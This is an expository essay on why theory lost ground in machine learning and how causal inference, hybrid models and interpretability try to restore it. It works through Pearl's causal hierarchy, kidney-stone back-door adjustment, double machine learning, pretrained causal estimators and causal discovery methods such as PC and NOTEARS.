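# Causal inference, hybrid symbolic-statistical models and mechanistic interpretability: the return of theory in AI research

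## What counts as theory in machine learning, and why it lost ground

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since about 2012, most of its progress has come from training large neural networks on large amounts of data, and engineers found most of the training methods by trial and error. A theory here means a stated set of variables and assumptions that leads to predictions that could turn out false. A network can predict very well even when no one has such a theory of why it does or when its predictions will fail. Several research programmes are now trying to develop one. The case for them depends on how networks learn and on why many capable researchers decided to postpone work on theory.

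### How a network learns and how researchers test it

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. Deep learning uses networks with many layers.

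Four components define such a system, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set them out. The architecture is the function itself, f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. The data are pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The task takes the form of a loss L(θ), a single number that measures how badly the network does on those data. Finally there is a learning rule, of which the simplest is gradient descent:

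θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it from the weights lowers the loss a little. The multiplier η is the learning rate. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step many times. An experimenter can record every weight and activation along the way, so Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is hard to develop because the process is complex, not because it is hidden.

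A flexible enough network can reach a low loss on its training data by memorising the examples, so researchers hold some data back and measure the error on that. The statistician Leo Breiman worked this way for the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes one project, which aimed to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. Breiman randomly split 30,000 compounds of known structure into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. The resulting decision tree (a sequence of yes–no questions) was right 95% of the time, both for compounds that contained chlorine and for those that did not.

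The random split gives the 95% its meaning and also limits it. It ensures that the training and test examples come from the same source, which matches the one assumption Breiman found in the theory of such methods: that every example is an independent draw from a single unknown distribution. When the conditions of use differ from those of training, which researchers call distribution shift, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a classifier relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in 95% of the training data. It will score about 95% on held-out data too, but where the cue accompanies the right answer only half the time, its accuracy will drop to 50%. The original test set could not have revealed this problem, because a classifier that relied on a more stable cue could have had the same score and stayed accurate in the new setting.

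Testing on later data helps somewhat. When Breiman tried to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels, he trained on five years of records and tested on the next two (the forecasts gave too many false alarms). But such a test covers only the changes that occurred in those two years. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician D. R. Cox argued that much prediction concerns conditions quite unlike those of the data. One of his examples was predicting how a 10% cut in the medical use of X-rays would affect US cancer rates.

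### The case against waiting for theory

Cox was replying to Breiman's attack on the statistics profession, which divided statisticians into two cultures. By Breiman's estimate, 98% of them assumed a formula for how nature produced the data, such as a straight-line relationship plus noise, and then estimated the constants in it. The other 2%, along with a growing number of computer scientists, physicists and engineers, treated nature as a black box and looked for any algorithm that predicted well on held-out data.

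Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from an assumed formula describe the formula's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the formula resembles it. The usual checks for resemblance were weak. In a simulated problem with seven dimensions, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Black-box methods also predicted better. On a letter-recognition data set, a single decision tree had an error rate of 12.4%, while a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, had a rate of 3.4%, though its predictions were hard to explain. Breiman advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand afterwards.

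He still wanted good theory, and headed one section of an earlier paper "My kingdom for some good theory". He also noticed a problem with judging models by accuracy alone. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions. Each gave a different picture of the data, but their test errors were about equal, so there was no way to choose between them on accuracy.

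By 2008 the caution had gone, and Chris Anderson, editor in chief of *Wired*, announced in *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) that with enough data "Correlation is enough" and that the routine of hypothesis, model and test was becoming obsolete. His best practical example was Craig Venter's bulk sequencing of DNA from sea and air, which found thousands of unknown species about which, Anderson admitted, Venter could tell almost nothing. Discovering species without explaining them hardly shows that explanation is obsolete. The essay also credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with the view that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denies having said it, calls it silly, and reports that Anderson later told him "I was going for a reaction." Norvig's counterexample is a coin that lands heads 513 times in 1,000. Estimating a 51.3%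 chance of heads on the next toss requires assuming that the future resembles the past and that the coin does not depend on, say, the price of gold.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), argues that building human knowledge into AI systems slows the field down. The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Within one research project, however, the available computing power looks fixed, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This works and is satisfying, but over a slightly longer period vastly more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the ones that cannot. Building in knowledge also takes time away from work on scalable methods, and it tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder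 to use.

Sutton draws his evidence from the history of AI. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. Computer vision researchers discarded hand-designed methods based on edges and cylinders. Sutton's explanation is that the contents of minds, such as our notions of space, objects and other agents, reflect an endlessly complex world, so people cannot write them all down. He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods that can find such content, which he takes to be search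 and learning.

Sutton's argument is hard to answer because it holds even when the built-in knowledge is correct. Much of what the chess researchers encoded was true, and they lost anyway. Later developments have mostly favoured Sutton too. Simon and colleagues, who want a theory, grant that networks reach superhuman performance on a wide array of tasks while theory plays little part in daily practice.

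Even so, the argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. Sutton argues against building knowledge of a subject into a system. His argument does not rule out a theory of how learning itself works, which engineers could even use to decide how to use their computation. He also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and certain invariances. These are human ideas about images, though very general ones. Chess and Go also have fixed rules, so a program can practise under exactly the conditions in which it will play.

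### Two kinds of protest

In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the test-of-time award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper on a mathematically tractable learning method. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi called machine learning "alchemy". *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, summarises the charge that the field was piling up tricks that work well but nobody understands. The post adds that alchemists, too, made many useful discoveries.

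Yann LeCun, one of the developers of modern neural networks, replied that the charge was insulting and, worse, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has nearly always come before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. His better example was the field's own past. Researchers dropped neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with provable properties, because nothing guaranteed that training would converge, despite ample evidence that the networks worked. Insisting on theory held the field back. But the steam engine also supports the case for theory, because thermodynamics did arrive. Simon and colleagues cite it as a precedent for a theory that follows a technology and then explains much more than that technology. Rahimi and LeCun agreed that understanding was missing, but differed over how much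 that should worry a successful field.

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award in 2011, raised an objection that more time and computing power would not resolve. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Questions about association concern what one observation indicates about another, such as whether a symptom points to a disease. Questions about intervention concern what would happen if somebody acted, for instance by doubling a price. Counterfactual questions look back at what happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped a headache. Pearl claims that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

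For example, suppose storms come on 10% of days, but on 80% of the days that follow a low barometer reading. Then P(storm | low reading) is 0.8. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of a storm stays at 10%, which Pearl would write as P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.1. More records of readings and storms make the estimate of 0.8 more precise, but one cannot derive the 0.1 from them without assuming that weather moves barometers and not the reverse. Pearl argues that changing the training objective makes no difference as long as the system relies only on the observed data. He draws the same conclusion about distribution shift, since associations alone do not reveal which mechanism in the environment has changed.

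In the interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (Quanta Magazine, 2018), Pearl said that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". People often quote this as a sneer, but he also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

The limit Pearl described applies to machines only because of the data and assumptions they use. Randomised trials provide information about interventions, as does a program that acts and records the results. Pearl told Amstat News (2023) that the restrictions no longer hold for systems trained on text, because text may contain information from the two higher levels. A medical article, for example, may report what happened when doctors gave a drug. His 2018 statement that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about new interventions therefore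 applied to the machines of that time. The mathematical difference between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) remains, and experiments are needed to determine how much causal knowledge a network extracts from text.

### The theory that was there all along

The story so far might suggest that theorists had gone home. They had not. Statistical learning theory, which asks when success on a finite sample carries over to new examples from the same distribution, was producing results throughout. Breiman himself singled out a theorem of Vladimir Vapnik about support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Those nearest examples are the support vectors, and they alone fix the boundary. For classes that such a boundary can separate, with N training examples, Vapnik proved that

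expected error on new examples ≤ expected number of support vectors / (N − 1).

With 10,001 examples and 300 expected support vectors, the expected error is at most 3%. This is a theory in the full sense, and it was useful in practice. According to Breiman in 2001, support vector machines predicted more accurately than neural networks.

The classical guarantees then became less useful as networks grew. Large networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than they need to fit the training data. Many classical bounds on error rise with a method's capacity, roughly the range of patterns it could fit. For a network that could fit almost anything, a bound may allow an error of 100%, which is correct but uninformative. Simon and colleagues write that in practice networks generalise better than the classical approaches can guarantee or explain. The theorems still held, but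 they explained little about the systems people most wanted to understand.

The philosopher Mel Andrews argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025) that theory-free learning does not exist, because no set of observations supports a general conclusion without background assumptions. The "no free lunch" theorems are a mathematical version of this old point. They show that if all possible learning environments are equally likely, no learning algorithm generalises better than the others across all of them. An algorithm that does well in the actual world does so because its built-in assumptions match some of the world's regularities. People introduce assumptions when they frame the problem, collect the data, design the network and decide what counts as success.

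Andrews compares AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's highly successful system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, with a popular workflow in single-cell transcriptomics, which measures gene activity cell by cell. AlphaFold 2 takes in alignments of related sequences, because amino acids that vary together in evolution may touch in the folded protein, and its loss includes terms for the geometry of chemical bonds. The transcriptomics workflow reduces thousands of measurements per cell to a two-dimensional picture, and its users present it as free of prior hypotheses. When the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter applied one of its methods to a shape of known structure, the structure was unrecognisable in the output and false groupings appeared.

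The comparison is less clear-cut than Andrews suggests. AlphaFold's predictions were tested against experimentally determined protein structures, while the transcriptomics pictures had no right answer to be tested against, so the difference may be due as much to testing as to theory. Andrews also uses "theory" for any domain knowledge or conceptualisation. An assumption built into a network's design is not yet a theory in the stricter sense, because nobody has stated it or derived anything from it. Andrews's argument refutes Anderson's position but leaves Sutton's largely unaffected, because Sutton wanted general methods and never claimed that they come without assumptions.

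### The programmes and how to judge them

Attempts to bring theory back address different gaps in this record. Causal inference uses structural causal models, sets of equations for what produces what, to work out the effects of actions from data. A related line of work looks for relationships that stay the same across environments, so that predictions stay accurate under distribution shift. Hybrid models, also called neurosymbolic, combine a trained network with explicit logic or programs, and researchers hope they will follow known rules and generalise to new combinations of familiar parts. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the features that trained networks represent and the circuits that compute with them. Part of its purpose is to help with alignment, the problem of making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Learning mechanics, Simon and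 colleagues' proposed name for a mathematical theory of training, is meant to replace trial and error with quantitative prediction.

Four questions apply to all of them.

1. Are the assumptions explicit? The transcriptomics workflow had plenty of assumptions, and its users could not argue about them because they believed there were none.
2. Could the predictions fail? Explicit assumptions do not guarantee this. Pearl points out that some causal diagrams have no testable implications at all, in which case the conclusion rests entirely on the diagram.
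3. Do the results hold beyond the cases that suggested them? After Breiman's 32 solutions, an account of one trained network needs checking on others, including networks that differ only in their random starting weights.
4. Do they allow anything that larger-scale training does not? This is Sutton's challenge, and a gain on today's benchmark does not meet it, since on his account built-in knowledge always helps at first. The fair comparison is with an ordinary model given more data and computation, and researchers have to repeat it as computation gets cheaper.

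## Causal models: what data cannot settle and what assumptions add

Causal inference makes its assumptions explicit by writing them as equations. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and a noise term standing for everything the model leaves out. For patients with kidney stones, let S be the size of the stone, T the treatment and R the result:

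S = f₁(U₁),  T = f₂(S, U₂),  R = f₃(S, T, U₃)

Each equation works in one direction. Stone size may affect the doctor's choice of treatment, but the treatment cannot affect the initial stone size. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph, here S → T, S → R and T → R. Stone size is a confounder, a common cause that would make treatment and result correlate even if the treatment did nothing. Analysts usually specify the graph but not the functions. The graph is still a strong claim, mainly because each missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another. Whether the graph comes from medical knowledge or from an algorithm run on data is a separate problem.

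An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Under do(T = A), the second equation becomes T = A, which removes every arrow into T. As with the barometer, P(R | do(T = A)) can differ from P(R | T = A), because doctors no longer choose who gets treatment A.

The same equations define all three of Pearl's levels, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) lists as seeing, doing and imagining. Left unchanged, the equations generate observations, and replacing one of them gives the effect of an action. To work out whether A would have helped a patient for whom B failed, one finds the noise values that fit what happened, sets T = A and runs the equations again with the same noise. Even a perfect randomised trial can leave such a question open. If half the patients recover on each of two drugs, the result is consistent both with the choice making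 no difference to anyone and with every patient recovering on exactly one of the two.

### One table, two answers

The kidney-stone example comes from a real comparison of open surgery (treatment A) with a less invasive procedure (treatment B).

| | Treatment A succeeded | Treatment B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
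| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment B did better overall, but treatment A did better for both small and large stones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because large stones are harder to treat and most were treated with A. Patients with large stones made up 75% of A's group and 23% of B's.

To estimate what would happen if everyone received the same treatment, the back-door adjustment formula averages the success rates over the stone sizes of all the patients:

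P(r | do(t)) = Σₛ P(r | t, s) P(s)

The ordinary success rate P(r | t) uses P(s | t) in place of P(s), so it weights each treatment's results by the stones that treatment happened to get. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones, or 51%. The adjusted rates are therefore

A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 83%

B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 78%

and A comes out 5.4 percentage points ahead.

The table alone does not justify this calculation. Suppose the counts were identical but the rows divided patients by something the treatment changes, such as their blood pressure a week later. The arrow would then run from T to S. Splitting the patients by S would hide part of the treatment's effect, and with no confounder present, the crude comparison of 78% with 83% would be the right one. Both models reproduce every number in the table but recommend different treatments, and collecting the same data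 on more patients would not show which model is right. In the real case, we can choose between them because we know that a stone has its size before treatment, which the counts do not show.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that this situation is the normal one. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, as *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains it, for a given causal model one can find another that makes the same predictions about observations but different predictions about interventions. Similarly, models that agree about interventions can differ about counterfactuals. In the formal terms of *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher. The theorem shows that for almost all models no such collapse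 occurs. "Almost all" here means that exceptions exist, but a model drawn at random has probability zero of being one.

The theorem shows only that observations leave some causal questions open. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much they leave open in a family of simple models with n yes-or-no variables. Even with unlimited observations, the missing information about interventions grows in proportion to n², so ten times as many variables leave about a hundred times as much undetermined.

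### What justifies the adjustment

An effect is identifiable if the observed distribution and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. For back-door adjustment, the crucial assumption is ignorability. Let R(A) and R(B) be the results a patient would have under each treatment. Ignorability means that, among patients with stones of the same size, the treatment doctors chose is unrelated to R(A) and R(B).

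The formula also needs some less controversial conditions. One patient's treatment must not affect another's result, and each treatment must be a single, well-defined thing. Both treatments must also occur at every stone size, which we can check in the table. Ignorability is not checkable that way, because we would need to know how A's patients would have fared under B. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) calls this the main drawback of the approach.

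If the assumption is false, the adjusted figure is wrong by an amount that one can write down. Suppose surgeons preferred to operate on fitter patients, fitness U also helps recovery, and no one recorded it. In the simple case where U adds the same amount γ to the result under either treatment, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, give the relationship within a group of otherwise similar patients:

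observed difference = true effect + γ × (average U under A − average U under B)

A larger sample measures the left-hand side more precisely without separating the two terms on the right.

Other assumptions can take the place of ignorability. An instrument is a variable, such as a randomly assigned offer of treatment, that influences whether people take the treatment and affects the result only through it. If the instrument also affects the result directly, it can bias the estimate just as an unmeasured confounder can. The front-door method uses a measured intermediate step that carries the whole effect. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for deriving formulas for causal effects from a graph. The rules are complete, meaning that they can derive a formula for any effect the graph makes identifiable.

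### Machine learning at the estimation step

With one covariate that takes two values, an analyst can adjust by counting. With 20 such covariates, there are over a million groups of patients, most of them empty. The analyst can instead use machine learning, training a model to predict the result from the treatment and the covariates, using it to predict every patient's result under A and under B, and averaging the differences. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* that a model trained for accurate prediction may give little weight to the treatment, which is only one input among many, and that this shrinks the estimated effect toward zero.

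Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues developed from 2016 on, avoids relying on one such prediction. It first trains one model to predict the result from the covariates alone and another to predict the treatment from the same covariates. Subtracting the predictions from what happened leaves two residuals for each patient, R̃ and T̃. These are the parts of the result and of the treatment that the covariates do not account for. The estimated effect is the slope of the line relating them:

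θ = Σ T̃R̃ / Σ T̃²

In the kidney data, treatment A is coded as 1 and B as 0. Among patients with small stones, 24% received A and 88% recovered, so a small-stone patient who received A and recovered has T̃ = 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 and R̃ = 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. Repeating this for all 700 patients gives θ = 0.054, the same 5.4 points as before. The two estimates are close but need not match exactly, because the slope gives more weight to groups in which both treatments were common. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to the plain average effect over a population.

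The residuals help because an error in θ now depends on products of the errors in the two predictions. If each prediction is off by about 0.1, the products are around 0.01. Statisticians call this property orthogonality. If a model memorises its training patients, however, their residuals come out artificially small. Cross-fitting avoids this by training the models on one part of the data, computing residuals on the other, then swapping the parts and combining the results. With both precautions, as Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, analysts can use flexible learners and even covariates such as text and images. Neither precaution removes hidden confounding. If fitness is missing from the covariates, its influence stays in both residuals and therefore in the slope.

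### Networks pretrained on synthetic causal models

Choosing and tuning an estimator for every new data set takes time and expertise. Since 2025, several groups have trained networks that take an entire data set as input and return an estimated effect in one pass, without changing their weights.

In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) train a neural network entirely on simulated data. A program draws a random structural causal model and generates a table of observations from it. The program then replaces the treatment equation, as do() prescribes, and generates the results of that intervention. The network receives the observations and a query, and gradient descent raises the probability it assigns to the true interventional result. After training on millions of these simulated models, the network can process a table from a new one. It is small, with 7.3 million weights, and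 trained in 48 hours on a single graphics card.

The arrangement partly follows Sutton's advice, since the estimation procedure comes from computation rather than from a statistician. But the causal assumptions are still in the program that generates the worlds, which acts as a Bayesian prior. Do-PFN's prior includes worlds with hidden confounders, where the observations do not determine the effect, so that the network can learn to spread its answer over a range of possible effects. In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) exclude such worlds. They take a real or synthetic table, use some columns as covariates, relabel two others as the expected results with and without treatment, and assign treatment at random with probabilities that depend only on the covariates. This ensures that ignorability holds in every training example. They prove that with unlimited data the ideal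 estimate converges to the truth if and only if the prior contains only identifiable effects.

CausalPFN has no basis for signalling a hidden confounder, because none of its training worlds had one. Do-PFN can widen its range of estimates to allow for one, but how much depends on how often its programmers' generator produced confounded worlds. When two worlds fit the observations equally well, the data cannot change the relative probability the programmers gave them.

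Both networks did well in their developers' tests. Do-PFN estimated effects about as well as a method given the true graph, and better than double machine learning and other common estimators, on six types of causal graph with 100 synthetic data sets each. These data sets came from the same kinds of equations as its training data. CausalPFN had the best average rank for individual effects across 310 benchmark tasks (2.30, against 3.57 for the next method), but two older methods ranked slightly ahead of it for average effects.

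Later comparisons are more mixed. Stith and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CausalPFN, used data on a job-training programme with simulated earnings, so the true effects were known. The table gives the error in the estimated average effect, as a percentage of the true average effect, for two comparison groups.

| Method | Error, first group | Error, second group | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
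| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 s |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 s |
| CausalFM, a 2026 successor | 94% | 95% | 31 s |
| Double machine learning | 34% | 29% | 1,808 s |
| Separate outcome model per treatment | 28% | 4% | 1,803 s |

The speed advantage is real, and CausalPFN competes with carefully tuned methods. Estimates from Do-PFN and CausalFM were only a small fraction of the true effect. Mourao and colleagues tested CausalPFN in simulations based on medical records, with every confounder measured. Even though ignorability held, in one scenario with 200 patients its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 76% of the time, against 94.5% for adjustment with ordinary logistic regression. Stith and colleagues point out that Mourao's team may not have applied CausalPFN's calibration step, which widens intervals that are too narrow.

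The design of the prior is one likely cause. According to *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), a mismatch between the synthetic worlds and the real one can bias the estimates. For instance, if the generator rarely produces strong confounding, the network may correct too little for it. Newer work tries to improve the models' statistical properties. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) notes that earlier models had at best a proof that their estimates approach the truth as data grow. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) trains on both possible results for the same individual. Noise common to both cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so fewer individuals are needed.

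Jung and colleagues designed a more revealing test. They generated 40 synthetic worlds and ran each estimator on the same world several times, with different variables visible: the confounder, an intermediate step, an instrument or indirect measurements of the confounder. No pretrained effect estimator was best in every setting. CausalPFN's estimates changed when the researchers reversed the direction of confounding, even though the true effect stayed the same. When they doubled the true effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not change to match. Pairing a general-purpose predictor for tables with an explicit causal formula gave the lowest error in three of the four settings. These results suggest that an explicit formula is still useful even when a large pretrained model makes the predictions.

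### Comparison with randomised trials

Researchers need a randomised trial to compare against when they test whether an estimator recovers the truth from real records, because simulations cannot show this. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde took a randomised trial of a job-training programme, replaced its control group with people from national surveys, and found that standard econometric methods often failed to reproduce the trial's result. Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba later came much closer by matching people on their estimated probability of joining the programme, but Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd found that this success depended heavily on the choice of people and covariates.

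Stith and colleagues' benchmark uses LaLonde's data but simulates earnings from only the recorded covariates, treatment and random noise. Ignorability therefore holds by construction. LaLonde's comparison was troubling because people who enrol may differ in ways nobody recorded, and the benchmark excludes that possibility.

Two other tests use real trials directly. Balazadeh and colleagues used CausalPFN to rank customers in five large marketing trials by how much an advertisement would influence them, and on samples of up to 64,000 customers it did about as well as the best older method. Jung and colleagues used estimators to predict a treatment's effect on something measured before the treatment began, such as earlier earnings, so the true effect was zero. In a trial of bonuses for unemployed people in Illinois, CausalFM had the lowest error of all the methods and Do-PFN the highest. This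 test is useful for detecting spurious effects, but an estimator that always returned zero would get a perfect score, and CausalFM's estimates were also close to zero in the job-training benchmark. All these trials assigned treatment at random, so there was no confounding to remove. None of these tests shows that a pretrained network can recover a trial's result from records in which people or their doctors chose the treatment.

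### How wrong the assumption would have to be

The obvious objection to all these methods is that their conclusions depend on an assumption nobody can test. Balazadeh and colleagues accept that their own network has no guarantee of validity unless ignorability holds, and that deciding whether to rely on the network takes expert knowledge of the subject.

One reply is to drop the assumption. If nothing is known about how doctors chose, the 350 patients who received B might all have succeeded with A, or all have failed. Treatment A's success rate for everyone could then be anywhere from 39% to 89%, and B's anywhere from 41% to 91%. The advantage of A over B could be anything from −52 to +48 points. These bounds are valid but almost useless to a patient choosing a treatment.

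Sensitivity analysis narrows that range without reducing it to a single number. The analyst specifies how strong hidden confounding might be and calculates the lowest and highest effects compatible with it. Jung and colleagues' formula gives a rough version for the kidney stones. A hidden factor would cancel A's lead of 5.4 points if it raised the chance of success by 18 points and were 30 percentage points more common among A's patients than among B's with stones of the same size, because 0.18 × 0.30 = 0.054. Stone size changes the chance of success by 18 to 20 points, and small stones were 52 points more common in one treatment group than in the other. A hidden factor as influential as stone size, and a little over half as unevenly distributed, would therefore cancel A's lead.

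A's lead is also uncertain because of chance. With 700 patients, its 95% interval runs from about −1 to +12 points. Ten times as many patients would narrow the interval to about 3 to 8 points but would not reduce any bias from the hidden factor.

Pretrained networks can do this step too. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) trains one that takes a data set and an assumed level of hidden confounding and returns the bounds. The analyst still has to choose that level and argue for it, because the data do not reveal it. A critic can respond by naming a possible hidden confounder, such as the patients' fitness, which surgeons may be able to judge even though no one recorded it.

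## Learning causal graphs and causal variables from data

In the kidney-stone example, the causal graph came from medical knowledge, but often nobody knows the graph. A cell has thousands of genes that regulate one another, and biologists want an algorithm to work out from measurements which gene acts on which. Researchers call this task causal discovery. It assumes that someone has already listed the variables. A robot with a camera receives only pixels, so it would have to find the variables as well as the arrows between them.

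### What independence reveals

Suppose a flat battery stops a car's engine, which makes the driver late, forming the causal chain battery → engine → late. Flat batteries and lateness are correlated, but they are independent given the state of the engine. On days when the engine failed, for example, knowing whether the battery was flat doesn't help predict whether the driver was late.

A fork, battery ← engine → late, implies the same thing. It is absurd as mechanics, but an algorithm sees only columns of numbers. Writing b, e and l for the three variables, the chain and the fork correspond to two ways of writing one distribution:

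P(b) P(e | b) P(l | e) = P(e) P(b | e) P(l | e)

The two sides are equal because P(b) P(e | b) and P(e) P(b | e) are both the probability of b and e together. The fork can therefore produce any data that the chain can. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and observations alone can at best narrow the possibilities to one such class.

In a collider, two causes share an effect, as in battery → engine ← empty tank. The causes are independent overall but become dependent once the engine's state is known. If the engine failed and the battery was fine, an empty tank becomes more likely. Colliders allow an algorithm to recover the direction of some arrows from independence alone.

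The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses them systematically. With all four variables, the true graph is battery → engine ← tank and engine → late.

1. Link every pair of variables, which gives six links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. Battery–tank goes.
3. Test the remaining pairs for independence given one neighbour, then given two, and so on. Remove the link whenever a test succeeds, and record which variables separated the pair. Battery–late and tank–late both go, because the engine separates them.
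4. Look for two unlinked variables with a shared neighbour. If that neighbour was not among the variables that separated them, it is a collider. Battery and tank needed nothing to separate them, so both arrows point into the engine.
5. Orient any link that has only one possible direction left. An arrow from late to engine would create a collider between battery and late, which contradicts step 3. The arrow therefore runs from engine to late.

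Here PC recovers the whole graph. Without the tank column, it would stop at battery–engine–late with no arrows at all.

The algorithm assumes no unmeasured common causes. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that no independence in the data comes from two effects that happen to cancel each other out. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, note that faithfulness is untestable. In a finite sample, some of the independence tests will give wrong results, and a link wrongly removed in step 2 can reverse arrows in step 5.

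Experiments can settle causal questions that observational data leave open. *A Primer on Learning in Bayesian Networks for Computational Biology* gives a simple example with two correlated genes, X and Y. If inhibiting X limits the values of Y, but X still takes its full range of values when Y is inhibited, then X influences Y.

### Noise and gradients as sources of direction

With stronger assumptions, researchers can infer the direction of causation without experiments. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model that Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, assumes that effects are linear, that there are no hidden confounders, that the noise is not normally distributed, and that the graph is acyclic, meaning no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

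For example, let X and N be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Y = X + N. Subtracting X from Y leaves N, which is independent of X, as it should be if X causes Y. In the reverse direction, the best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2, and the remainder, X − Y/2, is 0 when Y is 2 or −2 and either +1 or −1 when Y is 0. The remainder depends on Y, so it cannot be independent noise, which rules out Y → X. If X and N had both been normally distributed, the remainder would have been independent in both directions, and the method could not have told them apart. Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed in 2009 that curved relationships can create a similar asymmetry whatever the shape of the noise.

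The other difficulty is the number of graphs. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ acyclic ones. NOTEARS, which Xun Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the search through separate graphs with a smooth optimisation problem of the kind that gradient methods can solve. Let X now be the whole data table, with n rows and d columns, and let W be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the strength of variable i's effect on variable j. NOTEARS minimises

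(1/n) ‖X − XW‖²  subject to  tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

usually with an added penalty that keeps the number of arrows small. The left-hand term measures how badly each variable is predicted from its supposed causes.

The constraint excludes loops. W∘W squares every entry of W, so no entry is negative and contributions from different loops cannot cancel. The diagonal of this matrix's kth power contains the total strength of all loops with k arrows. The exponential adds up these powers for every k, and the trace, tr, sums the diagonal. With no loops, the result is d. For two variables with effects a and b in opposite directions, the constraint's left-hand side equals 2cosh(ab) − 2. This is about 1.09 when both effects are 1, and it is zero only when at least one of the arrows is absent.

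### A clue in the units

NOTEARS recovered simulated graphs remarkably well, even where theory gave no reason to expect it. Reisach and colleagues traced this success to the variances in the simulated data. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus new noise, so variance accumulates from cause to effect, and least squares uses that pattern to choose the direction of the arrows. For example, if A has variance 1 and B = A + noise, also with variance 1, then B has variance 2. The model A → B has a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, against 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for B → A, so least squares chooses the correct arrow. Recording A in units ten times smaller raises its variance to 100. The errors become 101 and 52, and least squares chooses B → A, although the causal relationship is the same.

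Reisach and colleagues measured how often variance increases along the paths from causes to effects. In simulations like those used to test NOTEARS, it increased along more than 94% of the paths on average. They wrote a deliberately crude method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and a related method, GOLEM. After the researchers rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse. On a real data set of protein signals, variance increased along only 57% of the paths, close to the 50% expected by chance.

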